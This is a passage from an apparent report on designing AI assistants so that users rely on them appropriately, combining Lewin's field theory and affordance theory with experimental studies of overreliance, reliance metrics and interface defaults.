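# Designing AI assistants that invite appropriate rather than maximal reliance

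## Affordance, invitation and valence: how things draw people to act

An AI assistant is a language-model product that answers requests or carries out tasks for its user. Software companies now put one beside almost every text box, and it can do most of what the user was about to do there, such as answering a message or fixing a line of code. Accepting the help takes almost no effort, so people hand over work they would do better to keep and adopt answers they ought to check. Designing for appropriate reliance means building the assistant so that people rely on it where it serves their aims, including long-term ones such as keeping a skill, and do without it elsewhere. Designing for maximal reliance means getting them to use it whenever they can.

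How much people use an AI assistant depends partly on what it can do and partly on what draws them to one possible action over another at a given moment. Psychologists have studied the second factor since the 1920s, and designers later borrowed their vocabulary.

An email program might have a button labelled "Draft reply" above the empty message box. One click produces a complete, polite answer to the message on the screen. A manager with a full inbox and a meeting in ten minutes sees the same button as a new colleague who is still learning the language used in the office and wants to write it without help by the end of the year.

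### Valence and psychological distance

The psychologist Kurt Lewin used the word valence for the attraction or repulsion that a thing has for a person. In *Principles of Topological Psychology* (1936), he defined it in terms of a field of forces with a centre. Wherever the person is in the situation, a positive valence corresponds to a force toward the thing and a negative valence to a force away from it. By "force" he meant the direction and strength of a person's tendency to change what she is doing.

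In *Field Theory in Social Science*, a 1951 collection of his papers, Lewin wrote that the valence of an activity depends on both the nature of the activity and the person's needs at the time. A hungrier person will settle for poorer food. Similarly, with a backlog at five to ten, the manager finds an adequate draft very good, though he would have found it bland on a quiet afternoon.

The same work gives the pull toward a goal as

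*f*(A,G) = *F*[*Va*(G), *e*(A,G)]

Here *f*(A,G) is the force toward the goal G on a person at point A, *Va*(G) is the valence of the goal, and *e*(A,G) is the psychological distance, or how far off the goal seems to the person. With software, the steps and effort needed to reach the goal are a fair measure of this distance. The force grows with valence and usually weakens with distance. Lewin did not specify the function *F*, so the formula doesn't imply that halving the distance doubles the force.

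Lewin had mixed evidence for the distance term. Sara Fajans placed goals between 8 and 100 centimetres out of reach of children aged one to six, and the children kept trying longer when the goal was nearer. Nearness could strengthen the pull, or children facing a wide gap could see sooner that they cannot cross it. Lewin thought the second explanation fitted the older children better. Rats ran faster as they neared a goal, but nursery-school children who pulled a marble toward themselves showed no consistent speeding up. He concluded that physical and psychological distance may diverge in quite different ways in different circumstances, so the number of clicks an action takes may not measure how far away it feels.

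Repulsion also depends on distance, and usually fades faster than attraction as distance grows. Lewin's example is a three-year-old at the seaside who wants a toy swan floating in the waves. Far up the beach, his attraction to the swan is stronger than his fear of the waves, so he walks toward it. Close to the water the fear is stronger and he backs off, and in between he wavers. A child who dislikes spinach likewise resists more with each step toward eating it (hand on the table, spoon, food on the spoon), yet once he is chewing he tries to finish the bite. If putting off a difficult email works the same way, the aversion to writing peaks just before the first sentence, which is when the user sees the "Draft reply" button.

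Kurt Koffka, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, used a letter box to illustrate how an object's pull on us depends on our needs. As *The field and landscape of affordances* (Kiverstein, van Dijk and Rietveld, 2019) recounts, a letter box can make us break off a conversation and cross the street when we have an important letter to post, but it leaves us indifferent when we have none. Koffka explained the difference by separating the "geographical" environment, which everyone shares, from the "behavioural" environment, which is the world as it appears to one individual. He illustrated the same distinction with the story of a rider who crosses what he takes to be a snow-covered plain, learns afterwards that it was the frozen Lake of Constance, and drops dead of shock. Someone who sends a fluent draft with a wrong date in it likewise acts on how reliable the draft appears.

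### Affordances and signifiers

James Gibson, who was Koffka's colleague at Smith College in the 1930s, accepted that people see what things are good for, but rejected the idea that a person's need at the moment creates that usefulness. He wrote that Koffka's distinction was "surely mischievous" if it meant that every animal lives in a private world. He coined the word affordance for an action that a thing makes possible for a given kind of user, whether or not that user wants it now. For example, a letter box affords posting letters even to people who have nothing to post.

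An affordance still depends on who the user is. As Chemero (2024), in *Affordances*, puts it, an apple goes on affording eating to a person who is not hungry, while it never affords eating to a cat. In the first published experiment on the subject, William Warren asked people in 1984 whether they could climb stairs of various heights. They judged correctly, and their judgements varied with the length of their own legs. So the thing to hold on to is that affordances vary with abilities and valences vary with needs. (Ecological psychologists, as Gibson's followers call themselves, still argue over whether an affordance is a disposition of the object or a relation between object and animal. Nothing about the email program turns on it.)

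The button therefore affords the manager and the learner the same thing, a presentable message for one click, even when neither has any mail to answer. The valence differs because the draft takes an item off both their lists, but the learner also misses a chance to write a letter herself.

Designers learned the word "affordance" from Donald Norman's *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), which used it for what people take an object to be good for. Chemero points out that this makes Norman's affordances a kind of mental representation, closer to the felt pull described by the Gestalt psychologists than to anything Gibson meant. Confusion followed as designers began to speak of "adding an affordance" when they had drawn an arrow on a screen. Norman clarified the terms in the revised edition of 2013, titled *The Design of Everyday Things*, by keeping "affordance" for what is possible and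 using "signifier" for a perceptible cue that it is possible, such as a label or a handle.

The distinction matters more for assistants than for door handles because so little of what an assistant can do is visible. Suppose the email program had an assistant in a side panel for a year before anyone added the button. The affordance already existed, because the manager could have opened the panel, pasted in the message and asked for a reply. The button added a signifier and, separately, removed several steps. Lewin wrote that a person in unfamiliar surroundings cannot tell whether a given action leads toward the goal or away from it, and that this uncertainty usually acts like an impassable obstacle. An empty chat box puts many people in that position, and a labelled button shows them which action leads toward the goal.

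### From what is possible to what attracts

Gibson's account does not explain why people act on some affordances and not others. At any moment a person has thousands of affordances available and acts on hardly any of them. To borrow an example from Chemero, the device you are reading this on affords throwing across the room, but few readers will have considered it. If affordances stay the same while behaviour changes from minute to minute, then affordances alone cannot explain the behaviour.

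In *Affordances can invite behavior* (2012), Withagen, De Poel, Araújo and colleagues proposed the repair that most later writers use. Drawing on industrial design, architecture and phenomenology, they argued that some affordances can attract or repel people. An invitation is an affordance that a particular person feels drawn to act on in the present situation. Whether an affordance invites someone depends on her surroundings together with her abilities, her culture and her history with such things. This account covers Koffka's letter box without making the box private to the person who sees it, since the same box affords posting to everybody and invites whoever has a letter to post.

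Kiverstein and colleagues call the two levels the landscape of affordances and the field of relevant affordances. The landscape is everything an environment offers to people who share a way of life, with its skills and customs. The field is the part of the landscape that attracts one individual at a given moment. In their example, a striker in a football match feels drawn to pass or to shoot, while the trainer on the sideline sees a gap between two defenders that the striker has missed, and shouts. The gap was already in the landscape, and the shout may bring it into the striker's field. A pop-up that proposes a draft serves roughly the same purpose as the shout, except that a trainer usually knows what the player is trying to do.

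Custom also affects what draws people to act. People in a restaurant eat from their own plates and not from those of strangers at the next table, although the food there is just as edible.

The manager and the learner in the office share a landscape but have different fields. In his, little stands out except "Draft reply". In hers, the button competes with the dictionary and the empty box, because she is in two situations at once, answering a colleague and learning a language. Lewin called such situations overlapping. He held that each affects behaviour in proportion to its weight for the person at that moment, that the weights fluctuate while the person decides, and that deciding takes longest when the opposing forces are about equal. One would therefore expect the manager to click at once and the learner to hesitate, with the learner clicking more often late in the day.

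### How strongly, and for whom

Designers mostly work with degrees of influence, which the yes-or-no word "affords" doesn't capture. In *How Artifacts Afford* (2020), the sociologist Jenny Davis replaced the question of what a technology affords with how it affords it, for whom and under what circumstances. To answer how, she describes six mechanisms, named with verbs usually applied to people as shorthand for how strongly a design steers its user.

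| Mechanism | What the user meets | A version in the email program |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The design puts an action forward, and the user can ignore it | A coloured "Draft reply" button above the empty box |
| Demand | The user must take the action to go on | The reply box opens only after the user has asked for a draft |
| Encourage | Something the user wants to do is easy and well supported | One click gives a draft in the user's usual tone |
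| Discourage | The action is possible but awkward | The command sits three menus down |
| Refuse | The design rules the action out | The program offers no drafting for messages marked confidential |
| Allow | The action is possible, and the design neither pushes nor hinders | A plain entry in the "Message" menu |

Requests and demands start with the design. Encouraging, discouraging and refusing are responses to what the user already wants to do, and allowing can be either. A program can do several of these at once. For example, a coloured button for generating a draft is a request, and its position may also discourage typing.

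Davis's three conditions cover the other two questions. They are perception (whether the user knows that the function exists and what it does), dexterity (whether she has the physical and mental skill to use it), and cultural and institutional legitimacy (whether the people and rules around her support her using it). The manager and the learner can both see and press the button. They differ in dexterity once the draft appears, since he can tell in a few seconds whether the tone is right for the client and she perhaps cannot. They may also differ in legitimacy. His firm may have told staff to use the assistant, while her language teacher has told her not to. Lewin would have said that both now also feel induced forces, which come from other people's wishes rather than their own needs.

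### Five things a designer can change

Put together, these ideas say fairly precisely where a designer can intervene. Gibson's affordance and Norman's signifier give the first two points, and Lewin's formula gives the next two. The fifth follows from the fact that people choose among several pulls and never respond to one in isolation. A designer can change:

1. what the assistant can do;
2. what is visible of it;
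3. how attractive it is to use;
4. how little effort it takes;
5. how attractive the rival actions are, chiefly doing the task oneself and checking what the assistant produced.

The first lever changes what everyone can do with the assistant. If it drafts no replies to confidential messages, neither the manager nor the learner can delegate them, even if they want to. This lever is blunt, and it is the only one of the five that does not depend on the user's state of mind. The second lever leaves the possible uses unchanged but affects which of them each person discovers. It matters most for people who have not yet learned what the assistant does, and presumably less for the manager after a month, when he no longer needs a label to know.

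Designers have the most freedom, and the most room to go wrong, in making an action attractive. They cannot change the manager's backlog, but they can make the draft better or merely make it look better, and either will raise its valence. Lewin insisted that an activity's attraction is distinct from its ability to satisfy the need behind that attraction. An activity can have either without the other, though he added that the two go together surprisingly often. A company that counts clicks on "Draft reply" measures the attraction but not whether the click helped the person. The difference between attracting clicks and helping people is roughly the difference between maximal and appropriate reliance.

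Experiments by Lewin's students and successors suggest who is likely to fall into that gap. *Field Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on his school, reports that when experimenters interrupted a person's task and someone else finished it, this did little to reduce her own urge to complete it, particularly where her self-esteem was at stake. The urge fell considerably more when the two had been working on the task as partners. The experiments did not involve software, but they fit the guess that the manager, who only wants the client answered, will be content with a reply he did not write, and that the learner will send hers and still feel that something is missing.

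The fourth lever is making an action easier. Lewin distinguished driving forces, which push a person toward or away from something, from restraining forces, which only stand in the way. Changing either can shift behavior, but he argued that adding a driving force leaves people in a state of high tension, with more fatigue and irritability, whereas removing a restraining force gets them to the same level with little tension. His example was redemptions of American war bonds, which settled at a higher level from late 1944, when the Treasury made redemption easier. This is weak evidence because he offers only the timing, but the general point is plausible. Users complain about repeated prompts to try an assistant but rarely about a button that has become easier to reach, so the easier button may do more to spread careless delegation than any number of prompts. Likewise, a designer who wants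 users to check more will probably do better to make checking easy than to print warnings.

Designers seem to forget the fifth lever most often, since an assistant's button is so often the brightest thing in the window. Lewin's analysis of rewards shows why this lever matters. A child promised a treat for doing a disagreeable task will look for a way to get the treat without doing the task, so the promise works only if someone blocks every other path. For the learner, the sent message is the treat and composing it is the task, and a "Draft reply" button lets her skip the task. A designer who cares about her learning can restore a barrier, for instance by asking her to write a few words first. The designer can also make the work itself attractive, so that no barrier is needed. Lewin preferred this approach for children who disliked sums, and set the sums inside a game of playing store. A modest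 version would replace the drafting button with an offer to comment on the learner's own sentences.

Checking the draft also competes with pressing "Send", and the two users need different help with it, so a single setting will suit at most one of them. A short list of the names, dates and promises in the draft would make checking quicker for the manager, who has the skill to check but no time. That list would do little for the learner, who has time but lacks the skill, if the real risk is a phrase that sounds rude. She would need a note on tone or a plain translation into her own language.

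### Does "invitation" explain anything?

If the only evidence that the button invited the manager to click is that he clicked, then "invitation" doesn't explain the click, just as a "sleep-inducing power" doesn't explain why opium puts people to sleep.

Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, raises a related complaint from within the field. He finds two faults with invitations as a theory of agency, meaning an account of how creatures manage to act for goals of their own. The first is that invitations do not cause behaviour. Withagen and colleagues themselves later described agency as the capacity to adjust how strongly an invitation affects one, and this capacity is what needs explaining. The second fault, which he considers more important, is that an affordance can invite only a creature that perceives it, and to perceive it the creature must already explore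 its surroundings and direct its attention. The theory therefore assumes an agent and cannot explain where agency comes from.

Both points seem right, but they are less damaging than they appear because a designer doesn't need a theory of agency. Someone building an email program doesn't have to explain how the manager comes to have his goals, only what would have to change for him to act differently given those goals. Lewin likewise used "force" to mean the direction and strength of a tendency, without assuming anything about its cause. In *The Field of Invitations*, Withagen (2023) defends a similar division, arguing that affordances help us judge whether behaviour is appropriate, while invitations are needed to explain the behaviour itself. This distinction is useful here because in overreliance, what attracts a person differs from what would serve her.

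The circularity in the first paragraph is a more serious worry, but we can avoid it by measuring the need and the distance separately from the click. Lewin cites David Katz's report that chickens short of certain minerals came to prefer foods containing them, and that the preference faded once the deficiency was gone. Katz knew the need from the chickens' diet and the valence from their pecking, so the results could have contradicted the claim. A researcher could test the manager the same way by counting his unread messages and the steps to a draft, predicting on which days he will delegate, and checking the predictions. If he clicks just as often with an empty inbox, the explanation based on need is wrong, at least for him.

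The needs account might well be wrong about the manager after a few months. Segundo-Ortin emphasizes acquired habits, which make a person likelier to act on some affordances than on others because of what she has done before. He cites nail-biting and smoking as objections to an older theory that explained action by its survival value. They are also hard to explain by needs, unless one stretches "need" to cover everything. Withagen and colleagues list a person's history among the things that make an affordance inviting, which leaves room for habit, but Lewin's formula has no separate term for it. In the manager's first quiet week, the simple needs account predicts that the drafts will lose their attraction and he will go back to typing, while the habit account predicts that he will click "Draft reply" before he has finished reading the message.

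## What appropriate reliance means and how it is measured

Reliance is the observable act of handing a task to an assistant or adopting its output. It differs from trust, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. A manager who clicks "Draft reply" before he has finished reading the message is relying on the assistant, even though he may have no opinion about how good its drafts are.

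In their account, trust contributes to an intention to rely, and circumstances then determine whether people act on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it is worth. People also rely without trusting. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts her bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still her best option.

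People's attitudes toward an AI system are only loosely related to how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice, and found a correlation of .425. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did. A company that surveys its users about trust learns rather little about whether they act on the answers.

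Reliance covers two acts, delegating and accepting. The manager delegates when he clicks the button, before any draft exists, and accepts when he presses "Send". He can delegate without accepting by reading the draft and throwing it away. The distinction matters because delegating can be a mistake even when the output is flawless, as with the learner who wants to write her own letters.

### From misuse to overreliance

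Most of these ideas come from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads operators to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Its common cause is frequent false alarms, often because the designer set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is. They also used the term abuse for automating a function without regard for how this affects the performance of the people around it, a failure of designers and managers. A firm that puts a drafting button in every message window and leaves staff to catch the errors comes close to this.

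Lee and See asked how to design against both misuse and disuse. As examples of misuse, they cite an Airbus A320 whose pilots did not take over from the autopilot even as it crashed the plane, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the navigation system failed. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

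They also judged trust by more than its overall level. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. It has good resolution when large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and it is specific when it attaches to particular functions rather than the whole system. Without resolution and specificity, a user's trust can be right on average but too high or too low for nearly every task. AI assistants make both hard to achieve because users request every task through the same text box, and the assistant sounds equally confident whether it does the task very well or badly.

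*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance on language models as either adopting a wrong output or delegating where delegation is undesirable. This definition best fits current products. The first part comes from the automation tradition. The second part covers learners but doesn't specify who decides what is undesirable. This report judges that by the user's own aims. Underreliance is rejecting correct output or keeping work that the user would have done better to delegate.

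Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with the assistant's real advantage over what the user would do on the task without it. The same draft can therefore justify reliance by one person and not by another. Appropriate reliance must also respect the user's longer-term aims. However, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found three competing views of the concept and no agreed way of measuring it.

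### Two ratios

It is misleading to measure appropriate reliance by how often people end up agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, because many of them would have given the right answer without the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a sequence of this kind.

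Only the cases in which the user and the AI at first disagree reveal anything about reliance. If both gave the same answer from the start, nobody can tell whose judgement the user followed. From the disagreements Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios:

- relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI right
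- relative self-reliance = cases in which the user keeps her correct answer ÷ all cases in which the user was first right and the AI wrong

A person who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse. Two scores are needed because a single one could not distinguish people who judge advice better from people who follow it more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, so people accepted more good advice but also more bad advice.

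Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was right on exactly half of the 16 reviews, by design. When it gave only its answer, participants switched to its correct answer in 29.59% of the cases where they should have, and resisted its wrong answer in 71.87%. When it also highlighted the words behind its answer, the figures were 38.87% and 69.45%, and only the rise in the first was statistically significant (barely, at p = 0.05). In both conditions, participants were more likely to reject correct advice they needed than to give in to wrong advice, although overreliance gets more attention.

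### A hundred decisions

Suppose a user and an assistant face the same 100 decisions, and each answers alone.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right at first** | 58 | 12 |
| **User wrong at first** | 22 | 8 |

Of the 100 cases, the user gets 70 right alone and 80 by always following the assistant. A user with perfect discrimination would follow the assistant in exactly the 22 cases where only it is right. Adding the 58 cases where both are right and the 12 where only the user is right gives 58 + 22 + 12 = 92. In the other 8, neither is right, so choosing between their answers cannot help.

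A user who switches in 18 of the 22 cases and holds firm in 6 of the 12 has a relative AI reliance of 82% and a relative self-reliance of 50%. She gets 58 + 18 + 6 = 82 right, two more than the assistant. Her reliance is appropriate by the test that Schemmer and colleagues propose, which requires the pair to do better than either party alone. Someone with the ratios from the hotel experiment would score about 73 here, or 75 with the highlighted words, and would score higher by always copying the assistant.

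The user who scored 82 accepted 6 wrong answers and refused 4 right ones, so the usual definitions make her both overreliant and underreliant. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to those definitions for this sort of reason. They separate how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it from how well they choose when to follow it. She followed it in 24 of 34 disagreements, and the ideal is 22. Someone who also followed it 24 times but chose the occasions as well as possible would score 90. She therefore falls 10 points short of ideal reliance, 2 from following the AI too often and 8 from following it in the wrong places. A warning that made her generally more suspicious would address only the 2 points lost by following too often.

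Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original paper had concluded, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

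A user could reach 92 only if she could tell good advice from bad, and often she can't. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is always to follow whichever party is better on average. The true ceiling is therefore somewhere between 80 and 92, depending on how many errors the user can detect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice only 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that people often can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, and that explanations and similar aids have rarely helped as much as hoped.

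### The case for maximal reliance

Suppose the assistant improves until it is right in 97 of 100 cases, and the user alone would be right in only one of the other three. Perfect discrimination now adds only one correct answer. If the user is still right in 70 cases on her own, there are 29 cases where exactly one of them is right, and she must override the assistant in the single case where that is her. If she overrides it in two of the 29 and is right in one, the error cancels the gain.

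The user from the last example, with the same ratios of 82% and 50%, would now score about 92, five points lower than if she had accepted everything. She loses points because the assistant is now excellent. Her judgement is as good as it was when the same habits gained her two points with a mediocre assistant. She also spends time on checking, which the maximal relier does not.

This is a strong argument, and researchers studying appropriate reliance have not fully accounted for it. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier researchers who concluded that always relying on automation is appropriate when it is right 99% of the time and the human is right 50% of the time. Yet a user who sensibly does so fails Schemmer and colleagues' own test, because she only matches the machine's performance and does not exceed it. Raees and Papangelis likewise describe people who accept everything from a highly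 accurate system as merely complying, and call this inappropriate even where it raises performance. If accuracy is all that matters, that seems wrong. In one of the older experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, also on fake hotel reviews, even an ideal combination of human and AI judgement barely beat the AI alone, so participants had almost nothing to gain from being selective.

The argument assumes that all errors are equally serious and that the user wants only a correct answer from the task, but neither assumption always holds.

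**Unequal errors.** Suppose an ordinary mistake causes a loss of 1, and the one mistake that only the user would have caught causes a loss of 50 because it quotes a client the wrong price. Always following the assistant then loses 52, counting the two ordinary errors that nobody could catch. If all of the user's own mistakes are ordinary, relying on herself loses only 30, even though she is right 70 times and the assistant 97. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs for this reason. Her advantage disappears if a few of her own 28 extra errors are equally serious, so high stakes are a reason to check the items where an error would be serious, rather than to prefer the human in general. A check is worthwhile only when the chance of an error times the resulting loss exceeds the effort of checking. If the error rate falls a hundredfold, the loss needed to justify the same check is a hundred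 times larger. This reason for selective reliance therefore weakens as models improve, though it lasts longer for a contract than for a lunch invitation.

**Personal value.** Suppose the learner is deciding whether to move home and look after her father. The assistant may know far more than she does about care costs and employment law, so it is sensible to leave those questions to it. It might one day predict better than she can which choice she would regret. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such decisions have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, and that for many people, having weighed the matter themselves is part of what makes the decision acceptable. More accurate advice can't replace that weighing. She can still take advice, as she might from a friend, but she risks adopting the assistant's view of what matters without noticing.

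**Skills.** Wanting to build or keep a skill remains a reason to limit reliance even on an accurate assistant. It becomes more pressing as models improve, because the better the draft, the less a learner has to rewrite. How much skill people lose by relying on AI is a separate question, which experiments address. A learner's wish to write unaided doesn't depend on the assistant's error rate, but it could depend on why she values the skill. If she values it only as a way of getting the result, she has less reason to keep it once she can reliably get the result without it, and only she can say whether that describes her.

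**Noticing failure.** Ibrahim and colleagues dispute the claim that overreliance will fade as AI improves. They argue that as systems become more capable, their mistakes become more convincing and harder to catch, and that legal and social reasons will still require human oversight. The premise is plausible, but if errors become that hard to see, an ordinary user who glances over each draft will miss them too, and her check is a poor safeguard for the time it takes. Somebody still needs to keep the ability to detect failure, and to have the time and training to use it. For example, an office could have one good translator examine a sample of its outgoing letters, which would demand much less of everyone else than constant vigilance.

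A designer who accepts this should let the manager rely on a good assistant for routine mail almost without limit, but the learner needs something other than this kind of reliance, however good the assistant becomes.

### Why writing and advice need other measures

Schemmer's ratios require a first answer from the user, a single piece of advice and a known correct answer. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a speech has none of these. She often asks because she has no draft, and a researcher who makes her write one changes how she works.

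Ibrahim and colleagues describe further difficulties. An assistant's influence builds up over many turns, and comes from how it frames a problem as much as from what it recommends. A user may accept one sentence of an answer and reject the next, or keep the outline but distrust the facts. If the assistant's argument for option A persuades her but she then chooses B, it is unclear whether she relied on the assistant. The ratios also cover only what happens after the advice arrives, so they leave out the decision to delegate.

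They propose judging reliance by its outcome. Reliance is appropriate if the user relied on the model and reached her goal, and it is overreliance if she relied on it and did not. It is underreliance if she did not rely on the model and failed, when only relying on it would have succeeded. These definitions work for a speech as well as for a quiz, provided someone can say what the goal was. But they are oddly asymmetric, because underreliance requires that the other course would have gone better and overreliance does not. In the table above, the 8 cases in which both parties are wrong would all count as overreliance if the user went along with the assistant, though she would have failed without it too. Adding the missing comparison would fix the definition, but it would require knowing what she would have done alone.

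Other researchers look for traces that reliance leaves in the work itself.

### Signs in the chat log

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied whether a user's clicks and keystrokes can reveal overreliance. They recruited 77 people at two universities to do 15-minute tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot. Participants ranked 15 objects by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

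The researchers instructed the chatbot to make plausible mistakes and to defend them if challenged. They planted 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and measured overreliance as the share that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking, they compared each participant's performance with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Software cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Of the 154 groups, 54 passed a test on new data, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or clearly low overreliance.

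In the travel task, people who kept many errors pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs that they didn't edit. Those who kept few pasted one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. Careful users spent the first few seconds of a task reading the instructions. When ranking, they read the chatbot's answer and then worked through the list alone, whereas heavy reliers went back to it for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. In the summary task, heavy reliers scrolled quickly to a prominent spot and moved large blocks of text, while the others placed the cursor precisely and changed words.

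In the last and least expected pattern, nine participants stopped, hesitated and questioned the chatbot, with objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?" This pattern appeared only in groups with high overreliance. One participant reported arguing with the chatbot and being convinced. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking follow-up questions as a further clue to reliance, and this result shows how easily an analyst could misread them as scrutiny. However, the chatbot had been instructed to defend its errors. The same questions might have led participants to the truth if it had backed down when challenged.

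These signs are not yet enough to build a working detector. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model, and time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour. Most of the patterns appeared in only one of the tasks. Each segment of a participant's log was also given their score for the entire task, so the analysis cannot show when someone went wrong.

A deeper limit of the design is that the chatbot's material always contained errors, so copying it quickly was always a mistake. If the itinerary had been sound, pasting five times a minute would have been an efficient way to plan a trip. The logs record how closely people check the material, but whether they should check it more closely depends on how good the assistant is.

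### Similarity between texts

Reliance in writing tasks can be measured more directly, by how closely the finished text resembles what the assistant suggested. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, gave 47 people O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and two assignments, one with AI help and one without. The analytical assignment was to judge a character's decision, and the AI help was a complete answer. The creative assignment was to retell the final scene from another character's point of view, and the AI help was an outline.

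Two people writing about the same story will produce similar texts even if neither has seen a suggestion. Welzel and Vincent therefore used four measures to compare every text with the suggestion for its assignment, and took the texts by people who had never seen the suggestion as the baseline.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 | .050 |
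| Similar grammatical structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | .029 |
| Similar meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | .086 |
| Matching sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | .004 |

The increases are small, and the one for the match in meaning could be due to chance. Most of the effect came from the analytical assignment, where the overlap in words rose from 0.104 to 0.128 and the match in sentiment from 0.070 to 0.147. In the creative assignment, only the match in sentiment changed reliably.

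The experiment can't show that outlines influence writers less than finished answers do, because the kind of assignment and the kind of help changed together, and because a story will share fewer words with a list of bullet points than an essay shares with another essay. Participants' reports suggest, if anything, that outlines had more influence: of the 37 who said they used the suggestion, 22 had received the outline and 15 the full answer. Asked how they had used it, 22 of the 37 mentioned direction and 10 mentioned wording. Measures that count shared words will largely miss a borrowed direction, and the measure of meaning starts so high that it has little room to rise when a writer borrows one.

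Welzel and Vincent call what they measured adoption and reserve "overreliance" for cases where someone has shown harm. The suggestions in their study contained no errors, and they did not grade the texts, so a writer who adopted more may have written a better essay. In a small follow-up, four students wrote with live bars that showed how closely their draft matched the AI text they had consulted. Some tried to reduce the match, while one decided from the bars that there was room to rely on the AI text more.

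Neither kind of trace shows what the user wanted from the assistant. If the manager pastes six sound drafts and sends them unchanged, he will score high on both measures even though he is relying on the assistant appropriately. The learner might read a draft slowly, close it and rewrite the letter in her own words. Her log would look careful and her text original, but the assistant would have decided what to say and in what order, which may have been the part she needed to practise. To find out, someone would have to ask her beforehand what she wants to be able to do, and later have her write a letter without the assistant.

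## Visible buttons, ready-made suggestions and defaults

When a learner opens a message, she often means only to deal with it and hasn't decided what she wants from the assistant, though asking her what she wants presumes that she has. Within a second or two, she notices the options displayed in the window, while the rest stay in menus. Someone with forty messages to answer may well take the first option that will do.

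### Six ways of offering the same help

Suppose an assistant writes equally good text in each of the designs below. The designs differ in what a person must do to use the text or to avoid it. Davis's verbs give a rough scale of how strongly each design pushes her.

| Design | To use the assistant | To do without it | In Davis's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty chat box | Think of a request and type it | Nothing | Allow |
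| Button beside a text field | Click once | Ignore the button | Request |
| Suggested prompts | Pick one from a list | Ignore the list | Request, and encourage anyone unsure what to ask |
| Text that appears unasked | Press a key | Keep typing, having seen the text | Request, and discourage starting from scratch |
| AI answer above search results | Read from the top | Scroll past it | Request, and discourage opening the results |
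| Feature switched on by default | Nothing | Find the setting and change it | Encourage use, and discourage refusal |

Xie and Xie (2026), in *Software as Content*, point out that buttons and menus let people recognise a suitable action, whereas an empty text box requires them to think of one and phrase it themselves. However, someone else decides which actions the menu includes. A menu that offers "Draft reply", "Shorten" and "Make friendlier" leaves out "Tell me what is wrong with my draft", which a learner needs but may never think to type.

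Microsoft's guidance for designers cites Notion, a program for notes and documents, which opens a list of uses when someone selects the prompt box. The guidance presents this as a way to reduce overreliance, since the list makes clear what the system can do, but warns that such measures can backfire. The list could, for instance, lead people to use the AI for writing they would otherwise have done themselves.

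Unrequested text has a stronger influence because the user has already read it by the time she rejects it. Even if she deletes a suggested opening, it may still shape the one she writes.

Chat also helps more with simple tasks than with complex ones. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts and had them complete three factory tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot group reported less mental effort overall and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks grew harder. Neither interface led to consistently better decisions. A dashboard shows many figures at once, whereas a chatbot presents them one after another. Using chat as the interface for every task may therefore help least with complicated decisions, where people most want help.

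### Why defaults work

Suppose the email program places a draft in every reply box unless the user turns the feature off. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways such a default could change what people do.

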